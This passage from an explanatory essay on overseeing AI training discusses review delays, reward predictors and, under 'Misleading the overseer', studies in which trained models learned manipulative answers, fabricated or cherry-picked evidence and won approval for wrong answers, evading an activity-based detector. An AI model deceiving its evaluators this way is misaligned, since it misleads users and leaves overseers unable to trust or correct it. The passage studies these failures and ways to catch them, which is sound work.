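Faster reviews can help as much as more reviews. If labels stay useful for 21 days, cutting the review time from two weeks to one halves the required review rate. In practice, labels lose value gradually, and some lessons about the overseer's standards will stay useful through many versions of the policy. A predictor given the time of each decision could also learn a trend and project it forward, as Christiano suggests, but this won't help with a tactic the policy has only just started using.

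Policies can change within days during training. Liu and colleagues trained theirs for up to 1,200 steps, which took about 120 hours. The manipulative answers became established after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps, between the third and fifth days. A two-week review of a decision from the first day would have finished nine days after training ended.

The developer can deal with this by pausing training at intervals while the overseer reviews a batch of the policy's decisions, so that the labels describe the current policy. Four rounds with two-week reviews would mean eight weeks of waiting, compared with five days for a run like Liu and colleagues'. That may be acceptable for a major release but not for a system that has to adapt every day.

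A cheaper signal, which needs no outside evaluator, could help the developer decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. This likelihood rose while the policy was learning what the rubric asked for. With the weaker judge, it peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the judge's own score kept rising almost to the end. The method still requires a written rubric and can't detect faults in it.

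### Misleading the overseer

Fresh reviews correct the predictor's errors but not the overseer's, and training can make the overseer's errors more frequent. Suppose the assistant finds a kind of summary that deserves 0.2 but gets 0.9 from both the predictor and the overseer. Every review confirms the prediction, so retraining makes the predictor more confident and the assistant writes more of these summaries. The same would have happened in Liu and colleagues' experiment if they had collected new labels from GPT-OSS-120B, because it approved the manipulative answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements leave out this kind of overoptimization, since they treated the large reward model's scores as the truth.

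A model trained to score well on predicted human judgments can also learn to mislead people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using a reward model that imitated judgments people had made without a time limit. Training hardly improved the answers, but people approved of them more often. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before and 65.1% after. The trained model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to make consistent but false arguments.

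These evaluators, however, had only three minutes per question, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read. A slow overseer with five hours could check every quotation. In a second task, where people had ten minutes to test a program, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. Nobody in the study reviewed the trained model's answers without a time limit, so the study doesn't show how much a careful overseer would have caught.

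A simple calculation suggests that careful review helps a good deal. If the overseer's judgments differ from the truth by independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, even a perfect predictor of those judgments will overrate the action it ranks highest out of 100 by 0.56 on average. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.2 cuts the overrating by more than four fifths, to about 0.10. But persuasive falsehoods aren't random errors, and a policy may find the few that survive a five-hour review.

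Misleading answers are hard to detect from a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried a method that uses this activity and had detected deliberately planted misbehaviour almost perfectly. It did no better than chance on the misleading answers in their study.

A developer could instead have a second team review some of the same decisions differently, for example by working from the original sources without seeing the assistant's explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues similarly compared answers without the rubric and found a decline that the rubric scores had hidden. If the two teams disagree more as training continues, the assistant may be learning to influence one of them. If both teams make the same mistake, more reviews of either kind won't reveal it.
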